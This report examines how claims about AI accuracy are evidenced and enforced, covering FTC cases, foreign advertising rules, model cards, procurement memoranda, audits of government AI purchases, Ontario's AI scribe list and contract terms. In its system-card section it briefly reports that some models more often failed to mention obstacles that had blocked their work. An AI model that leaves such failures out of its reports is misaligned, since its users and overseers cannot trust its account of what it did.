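Lawyers use "AI washing" for any exaggerated claim about AI, and many of the FTC's cases under that name have nothing to do with accuracy. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes two that concerned promises of income. FBA Machine guaranteed that people would make substantial money from online shops run with AI-powered software, and the FTC said it defrauded them of more than $15 million. Air AI sold entrepreneurs a conversational AI product with promises of earnings and refunds. The judgments were $15.7 million, partly suspended, in the FBA Machine case and $18 million in the Air AI case. The FTC needs to know what customers earned to judge an earnings claim, but not how often the software made mistakes.

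Vendors that overstate accuracy don't necessarily face such large penalties. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) explains that when a complaint alleges only a violation of the FTC Act, the agency has limited ways to obtain money unless the company settles. It would first have to win an administrative order and then sue in federal court. Vendors of AI products have settled accuracy cases for little or no money, so the main consequences for them have been legal fees, publicity and long-term supervision.

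DLA Piper counted 13 AI-washing cases between 2024 and May 2026, and seven of the latest eight concerned claims made to businesses. One was against CMG Media, part of Cox Media Group, and two marketing firms. They had told small businesses that an AI tool called "Active Listening" picked up conversations from smart devices and used them to target advertisements. The FTC alleged that the tool collected no voice data and that the companies were reselling email lists at a large markup. Under the proposed orders, CMG would pay $880,000 and the two smaller firms $25,000 each. On August 19, 2026, DiResta still described the orders as proposed.

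According to Fleischaker, business buyers get the same protection as consumers. Most of the products in this report are sold to businesses, whose expertise could affect how the FTC interprets a claim. A vendor that sells the same product to banks and dentists' offices should expect the FTC to ask how a dentist would understand the advertisement.

The FTC has also narrowed one of its theories of liability. In 2024 it barred Rytr, which offers an AI writing tool, from providing a service that generates customer reviews, because people could use it to write fake ones. It set that order aside in December 2025. According to DiResta, the FTC reasoned that the complaint hadn't alleged that Rytr itself deceived anyone or knew that its users would, and that the order burdened innovation. This doesn't weaken the rule on accuracy claims. The FTC finalized the Workado order a month after the White House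 told it to review any orders that unduly burden AI innovation.

The agency still holds a company responsible if it supplies deceptive marketing material for another company to use, and the two smaller firms in the CMG case faced that charge. The same theory could apply to a model developer that gives vendors an unsupported accuracy figure for their sales pitches, though no AI accuracy case has tested this yet.

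### What the settlements leave undecided

A settlement shows what the FTC alleged and what one company agreed to do, but it sets no precedent for other vendors. Courts have reviewed the evidence rule itself, mostly in cases about health products. In 2015, a federal appeals court agreed that the pomegranate juice company POM Wonderful needed clinical trials to support claims about treating disease, but it found that the FTC hadn't justified requiring two. A court might treat AI claims similarly, agreeing that an accuracy figure needs a test but rejecting a demand for more testing than the FTC can justify.

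No court has decided how many cases an AI vendor must test, or whether it should advertise the measured error rate or an upper confidence bound. If a vendor finds one error in 200 cases, its measured rate is 0.5%, but its upper bound is about 2.3%. An advertisement for "under 1% errors" would be consistent with the measured rate but would claim much more than the test could establish.

It is also unclear when a vendor may rely on evidence from the company that trained its model. The FTC objected that Workado had relied on tests of a different kind of text, but it didn't say that a vendor always has to run its own tests. A vendor that sells an unmodified model for exactly the job the developer tested might be entitled to use the developer's results. A vendor that adds its own instructions and document search would have a much weaker case, because its product is different from the one the developer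 tested.

Many vendors advertise high accuracy and also tell users to check every answer. Sayyed notes the established principle that fine print doesn't correct a misleading impression created by a prominent claim, so "AI can make mistakes" in small grey type is unlikely to make an unsupported "99% accurate" acceptable. A prominent statement that the figure assumes human review is different, because it changes what the claim means. Courts haven't said how to distinguish the two kinds of disclosure for AI products.

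Buyers can't enforce the evidence rule themselves, because only the government can sue under the FTC Act. Buyers can sue under state law, but in some states, including California, a private claimant generally has to prove that the advertisement was false, not just that the vendor had no evidence for it. A company that suspects its invoice reader is less accurate than advertised may therefore have to pay to test it, even though the vendor never did.

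### The proposed statement on "suppression of accuracy"

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a broader theory of what AI companies promise in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). President Trump had directed it to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the FTC argues that AI companies market their systems as producing the best answers they can within technical limits, and that consumers believe this. It cites a figure that over 90% of users don't check the answers. Under the FTC's theory, a company therefore deceives consumers if it secretly trains its model to serve some other aim, such as correcting what its developers see as historical injustices, even if it is trying to comply with a state law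 like Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination. The company could avoid the charge with a prominent disclosure.

The proposal would do little to help a buyer who wants to know a product's error rate. Inside Privacy (2026) points out that the FTC distinguishes deliberate steering from hallucinations, which it treats as a technical limitation. A vendor can sincerely aim for accuracy and still sell a product that gets a tenth of its answers wrong. DiResta notes that a company may still deceive consumers if it misrepresents how likely its product is to give wrong outputs, so a stated error rate would need the same evidence as before.

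Critics from different political camps objected to the proposal. Sayyed, whose comment the think tank TechFreedom published, argues that the FTC treated a mix of slogans, many of them puffery, as one promise by the whole industry. The FTC offered no surveys to show that consumers understood the slogans that way. He would limit the theory to things that someone can verify, such as whether a system consulted the sources it was supposed to. He also points out that the FTC's only evidence that companies train models to distort facts is a news story about an employee's remarks. That is thin support, given that the FTC requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for their claims.

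Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), in their joint *Comments*, argue that "accuracy" makes sense for a medical classifier with known right answers but not for the behaviour of a language model as a whole. They say the usual remedy for a false claim is to stop making it, whereas the FTC would make companies redesign the product or publish a disclaimer. They also object to compelled disclosure on free-speech grounds. But they support the FTC's cases over claims about what products can do, including the case against Workado, and suggest using benchmarks as evidence for claims that developers choose to make. Their point about accuracy is a good argument for tying each figure to a specified job, such as copying the total from an invoice, for which accuracy is easy to define.

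Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"*, share the FTC's worry about a patchwork of state AI laws but oppose the policy statement as a remedy. They argue that to enforce it, officials would have to compare a company's stated ideology with its model's code and outputs, and so would end up judging speech. They compare AI systems to video games, which can express political values without disclosing them on the packaging. The comparison works for essays and opinions but is less convincing for software sold to do a job with a right answer, such as reading invoices, because people don't buy games to get accurate information.

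Sayyed's objection seems the strongest, because it rests on the FTC's own rules about implied claims and would apply whatever courts decide about AI and free speech. The FTC's notice was still listed as a proposal at the end of August 2026, and no final version seems to have followed. Even a final statement would have no legal force, so the FTC would still have to persuade a court.

CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and that it reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. These reports don't mention accuracy figures, and a demand for documents is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

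### Canada, Britain and the European Union

Canada has the most explicit testing rule. Under its Competition Act, a company may not make a public claim about a product's performance unless it has based the claim on an "adequate and proper test", and the company must prove that it did. In a 2008 ruling on a chimney-cleaning product, the Competition Tribunal said a test should control for outside influences and use more than one independent sample where possible. It also said the duty applies regardless of the seller's size or expected sales. A small AI vendor would therefore find it harder in Canada than under the American factors to argue that testing costs too much.

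A Canadian court has also penalised a company for claims that the regulator failed to prove false. Rogers, a telephone company, advertised that its Chatr service dropped fewer calls than new competitors. In 2013 an Ontario judge rejected the allegation that the claim was false or misleading, but found that Rogers hadn't properly tested the claim in some cities before advertising there. The court later imposed a penalty of C$500,000. An AI vendor that tests its product on English invoices and advertises the result for French ones would run a similar risk, even if the product were just as accurate on French invoices.

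The British advertising code requires marketers to hold documentary evidence before they publish a claim that consumers are likely to see as objective. It exempts obvious exaggeration, and it covers advertisements to businesses as well as to the public. The Advertising Standards Authority, which applies the code, can have an advertisement withdrawn but can't fine anyone. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first.

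The European Union's directive on unfair commercial practices bans misleading claims about a product's features, including the results of tests on it. Courts and regulators can order a company to produce evidence for a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. But the directive has no general rule that the evidence must exist before publication. The vendor that advertised in January and first tested in March would therefore be in a better position in the EU than in Canada, if nobody asked for its evidence until April. The directive protects only consumers, but a separate one on misleading advertising gives national authorities similar powers over claims made to businesses.

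## Model cards and other vendor documents

Consumer protection law requires vendors to have evidence for their claims, but buyers usually have no right to see it. Before a purchase, they have to rely on what companies choose to disclose, such as a model card from the developer of the underlying model or a questionnaire the vendor has filled in. Governments have started asking for such documents too, but few of the documents give an error rate for a particular task.

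### What model cards were meant to report

A model card is a developer's description of a model's intended uses, test results and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed cards of one or two pages. Researchers had recently found that commercial face-analysis software was less accurate for some groups, such as darker-skinned women. Customers were already using the software, and its documentation contained little warning of this.

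Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted developers to report results separately for each group of people and each condition that might affect them, such as the camera or the lighting, and for combinations of these. Combinations matter for office software too. Suppose the vendor of the invented invoice reader finds 100 errors in a test of 10,000 invoices.

| Invoices with an error | Digital PDFs | Phone photos | All |
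|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21 of 7,000 (0.3%) | 30 of 2,000 (1.5%) | 51 of 9,000 (0.6%) |
| Portuguese | 16 of 800 (2.0%) | 33 of 200 (16.5%) | 49 of 1,000 (4.9%) |
| All | 37 of 7,800 (0.5%) | 63 of 2,200 (2.9%) | 100 of 10,000 (1.0%) |

A Lisbon firm whose staff photograph paper invoices should expect about one in six (16.5%) to be processed incorrectly. It couldn't have guessed this from the error rates for all Portuguese invoices (4.9%) or all photographed invoices (2.9%). Splitting a test leaves few cases in some groups, so Mitchell and colleagues also ask for confidence intervals. The 16.5% comes from only 200 invoices, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 22%.

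"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also recommends that a card name the uses a model isn't suited to and explain the choice of measures and alert thresholds. Its sample card for a smile detector shows why results should be broken down by group. Overall, the rate for each type of error was between 4% and 14%, but the detector's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. Another sample card compares versions 1 and 5 of a program that detects toxic comments. Version 1 did badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 treated such words more evenly, so a customer needs the card for the version it is buying.

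Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creators. They doubted that standards could soon prevent misleading cards, and they recommended outside audits as well.

The format also suited the models of the time. A smile detector does one task, so its developer can report on every relevant condition in a page or two. There is no fixed list of tasks for a general-purpose model, and *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes a newer format, notes that the original guidance predates such models.

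### What developers' cards contain now

Leading developers now publish system cards, some of them over 200 pages long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, has about 40 pages on capabilities, including five on "real-world professional tasks". Most of the other pages cover safety, such as whether the model could help someone make a weapon and whether it misleads its users.

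The pages on professional tasks cover six benchmarks, including one of legal work, and a separate section covers healthcare. But a result on a benchmark of job-like tasks isn't always an error rate. GDPval-AA, another of the six, began as a rating based on comparing models' work in pairs, much as chess ratings are based on games. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 100 points means the judge prefers the higher-rated model's work about 64% of the time, and both models could still be getting half the jobs wrong.

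Anthropic reports the uncertainty for at least some results. It says Mythos 5.1's net accuracy on factual questions is slightly below Mythos 5's, but within the error bars. It adds that the newer model answered more of the questions, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. That difference may matter more to a buyer than the net score. If net accuracy means right answers minus wrong ones, a model with 60 right, 20 wrong and 20 unanswered scores 40, and so does a model with 50 right, 10 wrong and 40 unanswered. A firm that can't check the answers would want the second model, because one in six of its answers is wrong, compared with one in four for the first.

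OpenAI presents job-related results in its announcements. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has many sections on biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, while its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has the heading "A new standard for professional work". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the company said GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, and 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2. Such leads can help a business choose a model, but they don't give the model's error rate.

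The hallucinations section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a single subsection, on cases that users had flagged. Such cases can show whether a new model repeats known mistakes, but they can't give an error rate for ordinary use, and they can make a model look improved when it isn't. Suppose a model gets 5% of its answers wrong, at random. If its developer ran the same model again on the flagged errors, it would get about 95% of them right.

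### Whether the tested settings match the product

Anthropic sells one model in two configurations. Fable is open to everyone and has safeguards that block risky requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is open only to vetted customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the newer versions. In the September card, Anthropic notes which configuration it tested for each result and warns that Fable's safeguards will block some harmless requests. A security company that buys Fable after reading a result for Mythos may therefore get worse results than it expected.

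Safeguards can also make Fable's own score harder to interpret. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI noted that Fable 5.2's result on Agents' Last Exam leaves out nine tasks that used a fallback model. OpenAI is a competitor with a reason to mention this, but the omission matters to buyers. If the test had 100 tasks and Fable completed 55 of the remaining 91, its score would be about 60%. A customer who ran all 100 tasks would see between 55% and 64% of them completed, depending on how the fallback model did on the other nine.

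Tests also differ in how long the model may reason. In an August 2026 update on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI said it measures safety at the lowest reasoning settings, because most use happens there, and capabilities at maximum effort, to find the upper limit. Both choices make sense for judging risk, but a business that chooses a middle setting to save money gets no figure for that setting.

Added instructions also affect how a model behaves. OpenAI reported that in two tests the GPT-6.2 models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The company added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. A vendor that builds its own product on one of these models can't assume that its customers will benefit from those instructions.

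Anthropic ran most of its tests itself. The developers often say plainly what their tests can't establish. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a caution about its alignment tests, which check whether the model acts as its developers intend: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Most of the results a buyer would need to compare many models don't exist. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool that has gathered 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Even if every result were for a different pair of model and benchmark, the results would cover less than 3% of the possible pairs.

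These cards describe only one component of a finished product. If a vendor builds an invoice reader on GPT-6.2, OpenAI's card can't cover the vendor's instructions, document scanner or checks on totals. The buyer needs a document about the whole product, which only the vendor can write.

### The GovAI FactSheet

American cities can already use the AI FactSheet, a form for vendors created by the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies. Its 23 open questions cover matters such as a product's purpose, training data and performance. One question covers which performance measures the vendor uses and how the product currently scores on them. Vendors must complete the form to join the coalition, which keeps a public register of completed forms. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a form is complete and leave each government to judge the answers.

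*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports on 39 completed forms and on interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the forms from 1 to 3 on several topics, using a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 forms getting the top score. No form got the top score for performance. Twenty-one gave no performance results, though 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy or word error rate.

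The paper's overview reports 22 lowest scores each for training data and evaluation, but its detailed passages give 22 for training data and 21 for evaluation. The appendix has no counts that would settle the difference. The overview most likely applies the training-data figure to both.

Some vendors gave numbers, but these would have been of little use to a buyer. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", and others described their test data only as internal or proprietary. None of the reported tests used public data. Several vendors answered the question about performance by citing business benefits, such as a 70% to 90% cut in report-writing time.

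One chatbot vendor disclosed a precision of 79.5%, below its target of 90%. It gave buyers more information than most vendors did, which probably made it look worse, because officials could compare its form with others that claimed "high accuracy". Advertising law also makes it safer to use an adjective than to give a figure. All these vendors had joined a scheme that promotes disclosure, so companies outside it may well disclose less.

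In the interviews, vendors said that anything they send to a government can become public under records laws and reach a competitor. One said it wouldn't put its methods on the form because "that's our edge". Vendors that build on another company's model said they couldn't describe training data they had never seen.

These are good reasons for leaving out prompts and training data, but they don't explain the missing error rates well. A vendor can run its product on 300 cases and count the mistakes without knowing how the developer trained the model. It can also publish the count and describe the kind of cases it used without revealing how the product works. Perhaps the vendors had never measured an error rate, or had measured one and didn't like it. Kuehnert and colleagues don't try to infer motives from the forms, so we can't tell which from their study.

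Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the FactSheet still works as the start of a dialogue, in which a thin answer gives the agency something to ask about. One vendor wrote that outcomes "totally depend on the use case", and a city could reply by describing its own case and asking for results on it. A privacy specialist at one city recalled a vendor that gave an imperfect but willing answer because it trusted that the city wasn't trying to trap it. The researchers advise the coalition not to base a quality certificate on the forms alone. They expect agencies to need audits, pilots or tests as well, and suggest that governments share their experiences with products they have bought.

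The defence is convincing for a city with staff who can have that conversation. But both vendors and officials told the researchers that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed answers, and a small town is unlikely to press a vendor on its test data. Unless the vendor updates its public form, every other town also has to ask the same questions. The coalition could keep the open questions and add a closed one that asks how many cases the vendor tested, how many the product got wrong, and what counted as wrong. Vendors could answer without revealing their methods, and officials would notice a blank more easily than a vague paragraph.

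### What US federal agencies must request

Federal agencies must ask for documents whenever they buy a large language model, except for national security systems. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), an Office of Management and Budget memorandum known as M-26-04, set this rule. The memorandum carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI", so it is meant to ensure that models are truthful and politically neutral, not that they do a particular job well.

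Under M-26-04, an agency must request the developer's acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; user guides; and a way to report outputs that break the principles. Vought notes that cards often include a summary of the training, the risks the developer has identified, and "model evaluation scores on LLM benchmarks". The list doesn't include results on the agency's own task, so an agency that wants software to summarise benefit claims could satisfy M-26-04 with a card that reports no test of summaries. The government's rules on testing products before purchase are in a separate memorandum, M-25-22.

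Agencies may ask for more if their planned use calls for it. The optional items include accuracy scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions, and a description of any instructions, filters or further training that a vendor has added to another company's model. That description would help a buyer concerned about reliability by showing how much the product differs from the model in the card. Vought accepts that a reseller may know little about the model, and tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, which are far more sensitive than an error rate.

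Vought also advises agencies to state in the contract that the requirements are material to eligibility and payment, which would help them end the contract for default if a vendor refused to correct a violation. An agency could write a task-level error rate into its contract on the same terms, and a vendor that had exaggerated its reliability would then risk losing payment. The vendor might also face a case under the False Claims Act, which punishes companies that obtain government money by deception. Calling the error rate material wouldn't decide such a case, though, since the Supreme Court held in 2016 that a requirement isn't material merely because the government calls it a condition of payment.

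Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027 unless the director extends it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires an accuracy figure only for high-risk systems, which don't include an ordinary invoice reader. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or marks students' work, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices.

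Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be accurate enough for its purpose throughout its life, and the provider must declare its accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to give the tested and expected level of accuracy, any known circumstances that could affect it and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" asked developers to disclose much the same information voluntarily.

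Annex IV requires the provider's technical file to describe the test data, justify the choice of metrics, and state the expected accuracy overall and for specific groups. The file must also include test logs and dated test reports signed by the people responsible. Regulators can demand this file for ten years, but the buyer has a right only to the instructions.

The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy, a number of test cases or a margin of error. A vendor of recruitment software could declare 85% accuracy after testing 200 applications, and a regulator would have to decide whether that was appropriate. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance without an outside body. Separately, since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give documentation to companies that build on their models. It must cover several topics, including intended tasks, input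 formats and training data, but it doesn't have to include error rates.

The high-risk rules were originally due to start on August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, largely because the technical standards weren't ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

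The standards should supply much of the missing detail about how to measure accuracy. If a provider follows one that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes it complies with the matching requirements. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their first deadline in April 2025. That October they took exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. They also released a first draft, on quality management, for public comment, but the standard on accuracy and robustness hadn't reached that stage. Until the Commission cites one, each provider has to choose its own metrics and be ready to defend them.

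### What documents can prove without a test

A dated document that names the product version and the task proves what the vendor claimed at the time. Web pages change, as LexisNexis' blog title did, and a buyer may struggle to prove what a salesperson promised. A buyer that attaches the document to the contract has a specific claim to enforce.

Buyers can also use documents to refute a claim. Anyone who read the Norwegian students' published results could have seen that they didn't support Workado's 98% claim for blog posts. A buyer can similarly check version numbers, excluded cases and arithmetic. If the vendor reports the number of cases and errors as well as a percentage, the buyer can work out the upper confidence bound.

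Confirming a claim from documents is much harder. A signed report gives the signatory a reason to be careful, but the buyer still has to trust that the cases were new to the product and that the vendor didn't leave out a worse run. A buyer can remove some doubt by asking for the individual results. Suppose it draws 59 outputs at random from those the vendor marked as correct and finds, after about five hours of checking, that all 59 are. It can then be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the outputs marked as correct are wrong. This check would expose lenient grading but not a vendor that had picked easy invoices. The buyer has to supply its own invoices to rule that out.

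## Testing and contract terms in public procurement

US federal agencies have to test AI products themselves, as far as they can, before buying them. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the White House memorandum known as M-25-22, covers each stage of a purchase from the first statement of need to the end of the contract. Governments buy enough to insist on terms that a dentist's office couldn't get. In the purchases auditors have examined so far, governments made little use of that power to establish error rates.

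### From requirement to renewal under M-25-22

M-25-22 applies to agency purchases advertised since September 30, 2025, and to older contracts extended since then. It doesn't cover intelligence agencies, national security systems or common commercial products that include some AI, such as a word processor that corrects spelling. An agency buying the hypothetical invoice reader would have to follow it, because reading invoices with AI is the product's main purpose. If the same reader came as a minor feature of a popular accounting package, the agency probably wouldn't have to, although the errors would cost it just as much.

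OMB mixes orders with advice, and the difference matters to a vendor deciding how much evidence to prepare.

| Stage | What agencies must do | What OMB only recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Market research | Nothing on testing | Try products in realistic conditions; write requirements as measurable results |
| Choosing a vendor | Test the proposed products "to the greatest extent practicable" | Consider building a test environment on the agency's own network |
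| Independent evaluation | Use data that the agency has defined | Keep the data from the vendor and make it as close as possible to real use |
| Writing the contract | Secure the right to evaluate the product regularly; set out the vendor's testing procedures | Make the vendor monitor performance, correct failures and roll back a new version that falls short; tie payment to results |
| Use and renewal | Oversee the product under the contract's terms | Review its value periodically; decide in advance what would end its use |

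Keeping test data secret from the vendor is listed in the right-hand column, although it also matters for testing before award, because a test on invoices the vendor has already seen is worth much less. OMB also put its data rule among the terms for monitoring a product under contract, and it didn't mention data in its order to test before award. An agency could arguably obey that order by running the vendor's sample files, but it would learn very little from them.

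Agencies may also let the vendor do the testing. They must then monitor the testing closely and, if practicable, demand results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce. For an invoice reader, that would mean the test files, the product's output for each one, the correct answers, and the product version and settings used. An overall score such as "99.2% on 2,000 documents" wouldn't be enough. The contract must not stop the agency from sharing the vendor's methods and results internally.

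OMB sets no minimum accuracy, minimum number of test cases or maximum margin of error. One office might find it practicable to test 20 invoices and another 2,000, and both would comply. If neither found an error, the first could conclude only that the error rate was probably under 14%, and the second that it was probably under 0.15%.

### What federal agencies have done in practice

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases by the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) draws on 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. All of them predate OMB's memo M-25-22, so they show the practices OMB wanted to change but can't show whether agencies now comply. GAO picked the 13 purchases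 for variety, so they aren't a representative sample.

Several agencies bought AI without specifying what it had to achieve. The Defense Department first funded Maven, which looks for possible military targets in satellite and aerial images, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology quickly. Officials later found they couldn't hold vendors to weekly deliverables the contracts didn't define, and are adding performance requirements to the follow-on contracts. GSA got a chatbot because a seller of maintenance-tracking software offered it as an extra. An agency can't test such a product against requirements it never stated.

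Agencies also gave up some contract rights to buy AI tools faster. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted an AI tool to help communities write disaster plans and used an existing contract to meet its deadlines. That contract's terms didn't allow FEMA to require further testing from the vendor after the award. Veterans Affairs officials told GAO that a new contract can take two years to award. By then, the vendor may well have replaced the version the agency tested.

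FEMA staff also knew that another product, a model that assessed storm damage from aerial photographs, had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record for colleagues, and FEMA extended its use of the vendor for another 12 months. It has since retired the product.

GAO also found examples of better practice. Maven's managers gave several vendors small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger ones. GSA tests the leading models for USAi, its chat service for federal staff, partly to learn whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. In January 2023, Veterans Affairs dropped software that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, because it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost.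 The department didn't write down the lessons, though it had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention.

GAO recommended that the four agencies collect such lessons and submit them to a shared repository, and all four agreed. Only the executive branch can use the repository, so it won't help the cities that rely on the GovAI FactSheet.

Agencies may also be unsure how binding the testing rule is. GAO's summary of M-25-22 says agencies "are encouraged" to test before award, whereas the memorandum says they "must". The order is heavily qualified, so contracting officers could also read it as encouragement. Lack of expertise is another obstacle, as officials at every agency GAO interviewed said they had trouble choosing test methods and finding technical specialists.

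### Ontario's medical note-takers

The Canadian province of Ontario tested AI scribes, which record a medical consultation and draft the note, but gave the results little weight. Its procurement agency, Supply Ontario, drew up a list of approved scribes that took effect in April 2025. Doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists could buy from the list or go elsewhere. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026), the Auditor General of Ontario examined how 20 vendors got onto the list.

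Vendors first declared that their products met certain requirements, such as producing comprehensive notes. Those that did so went on to a scored stage.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average for the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 89 |
| Security | 93 | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
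| Note formats and languages | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

Accuracy counted for 4% of the points and presence in Ontario for 30%. Vendors needed 371 points in total to pass, with no minimum for any criterion, so a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still qualify. The average approved vendor would still have passed, with 393 points, if its notes had earned none. A vendor that scored zero for presence in Ontario needed full marks on everything else to reach 371.

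To judge accuracy, Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors processed them offline and sent back the notes, which medical professionals from two provincial health bodies then assessed. All 20 approved products made at least one kind of error:

- Nine made things up. Some notes added blood tests or a referral for therapy that nobody in the recording had mentioned, and others stated that there were "no masses found" or that the patient had anxiety.
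- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test, and six of these did so in both.

Doctors are supposed to catch such errors. OntarioMD, one of the two health bodies, issued guidance telling them to review the notes, but the software wasn't required to make them confirm that they had. A doctor who has just prescribed a drug can easily notice that the notes name the wrong one, but a missing detail is harder to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong.

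The province relied on vendors' word in other ways. Eleven of the 20 supplied no outside security audit or certification, and vendors had to describe how they controlled bias but didn't have to show test results. The Auditor General also criticised the province's online identity check, which uses facial recognition. The ministry responsible had accepted the vendor's test reports even though the test sample was too small and didn't reflect Ontario's population.

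### What two recordings can show

Two perfect notes would have provided very little evidence about a scribe's error rate. By the same calculation as for error-free invoices, the upper confidence bound on the error rate after two error-free notes is 1 − 0.05^(1/2), or 78%. A product that got three in four notes wrong would still pass both tests about 6% of the time.

A test this small can show that a product is bad more reliably than it can show that one is good. Six products missed mental-health details in both tests, which implies an error rate of at least 22% for each, at 95% confidence, if the recordings resemble ordinary consultations. Across all 20 products, 23 of the 40 notes missed such details, but the notes came from only two conversations, which may have been unusually difficult. The vendors may also have improved their products since, but Supply Ontario approved the versions that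 made these errors.

Offline processing made the results even less reliable. Vendors signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but the Auditor General warned that they could have run each recording several times or altered the output, though she didn't report that any had. If a scribe gets a note right 30% of the time, it has a 9% chance of getting the notes for both recordings right with one run each. If the vendor runs each recording five times and submits the best note, the chance rises to 69%.

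A fairer test was feasible. With 59 recordings, a product that made no serious errors could have supported a claim of "under 5%". Evaluators would have had to check 1,180 notes for 20 products, or about 300 hours of work at 15 minutes per note. That isn't much for a list that serves a whole province's health sector, and evaluators could have stopped checking a product once it had made too many errors to pass.

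### Supply Ontario's replies

Supply Ontario accepted four of the Auditor General's five recommendations to it and part of the fifth. It refused to give accuracy, bias, security and privacy more weight in future AI purchases, arguing that the mandatory and scored criteria together already weighted them appropriately. That argument is weak for accuracy, because vendors met the mandatory criteria by declaring that they did. But more weight alone wouldn't have solved the problem, because the accuracy score was based on only two recordings. If it had counted for 30% of the total, chance would have had more influence on which vendors qualified.

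The other half of that recommendation was to set minimum scores, which Supply Ontario agreed to do. This is the more useful change, since a vendor could no longer offset bad notes with points for having a local head office. However, Supply Ontario said the minimums were meant to emphasise security and privacy, and didn't mention accuracy.

It will also require vendors to submit bias test results, and its current scribe contracts already require annual security reports. It has promised only to "consider" live demonstrations, and to work with vendors on whether software could make doctors confirm that they have reviewed each note. A live demonstration would stop vendors from choosing their best run, but one or two recordings would still be too few.

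### How a contract turns a claim into a duty

A vendor that advertises "under 1% of invoices wrong" has made a claim. It takes on a duty when a contract says how the buyer will measure the rate and what happens if the product misses it. For the invented invoice reader, the terms might be:

> Before acceptance, the buyer will draw 2,000 invoices at random from the past three months and run each once through version 4.2 at its default settings. The vendor will not see them first. The product passes if it refers no more than 300 to a clerk and makes errors on no more than ten of the first 1,693 it handles alone. The vendor may ask for one retest on new invoices. If the product fails again, the buyer owes nothing. After acceptance, the buyer will check 300 invoices each month, drawn at random from those the product handled alone. If seven or more are wrong, the vendor will refund that month's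 fee. The vendor will run the acceptance test on any new version before release, and will restore the old version within two days if the new one fails in use.

The first paragraph sets out an acceptance test, which a product must pass before the buyer accepts or pays for it. Without the limit on referrals, a product could pass by sending every difficult invoice to a clerk. The limit on retests matters because even one retest raises the chance of passing by luck from about 5% to about 10% for a product with a true error rate of 1%.

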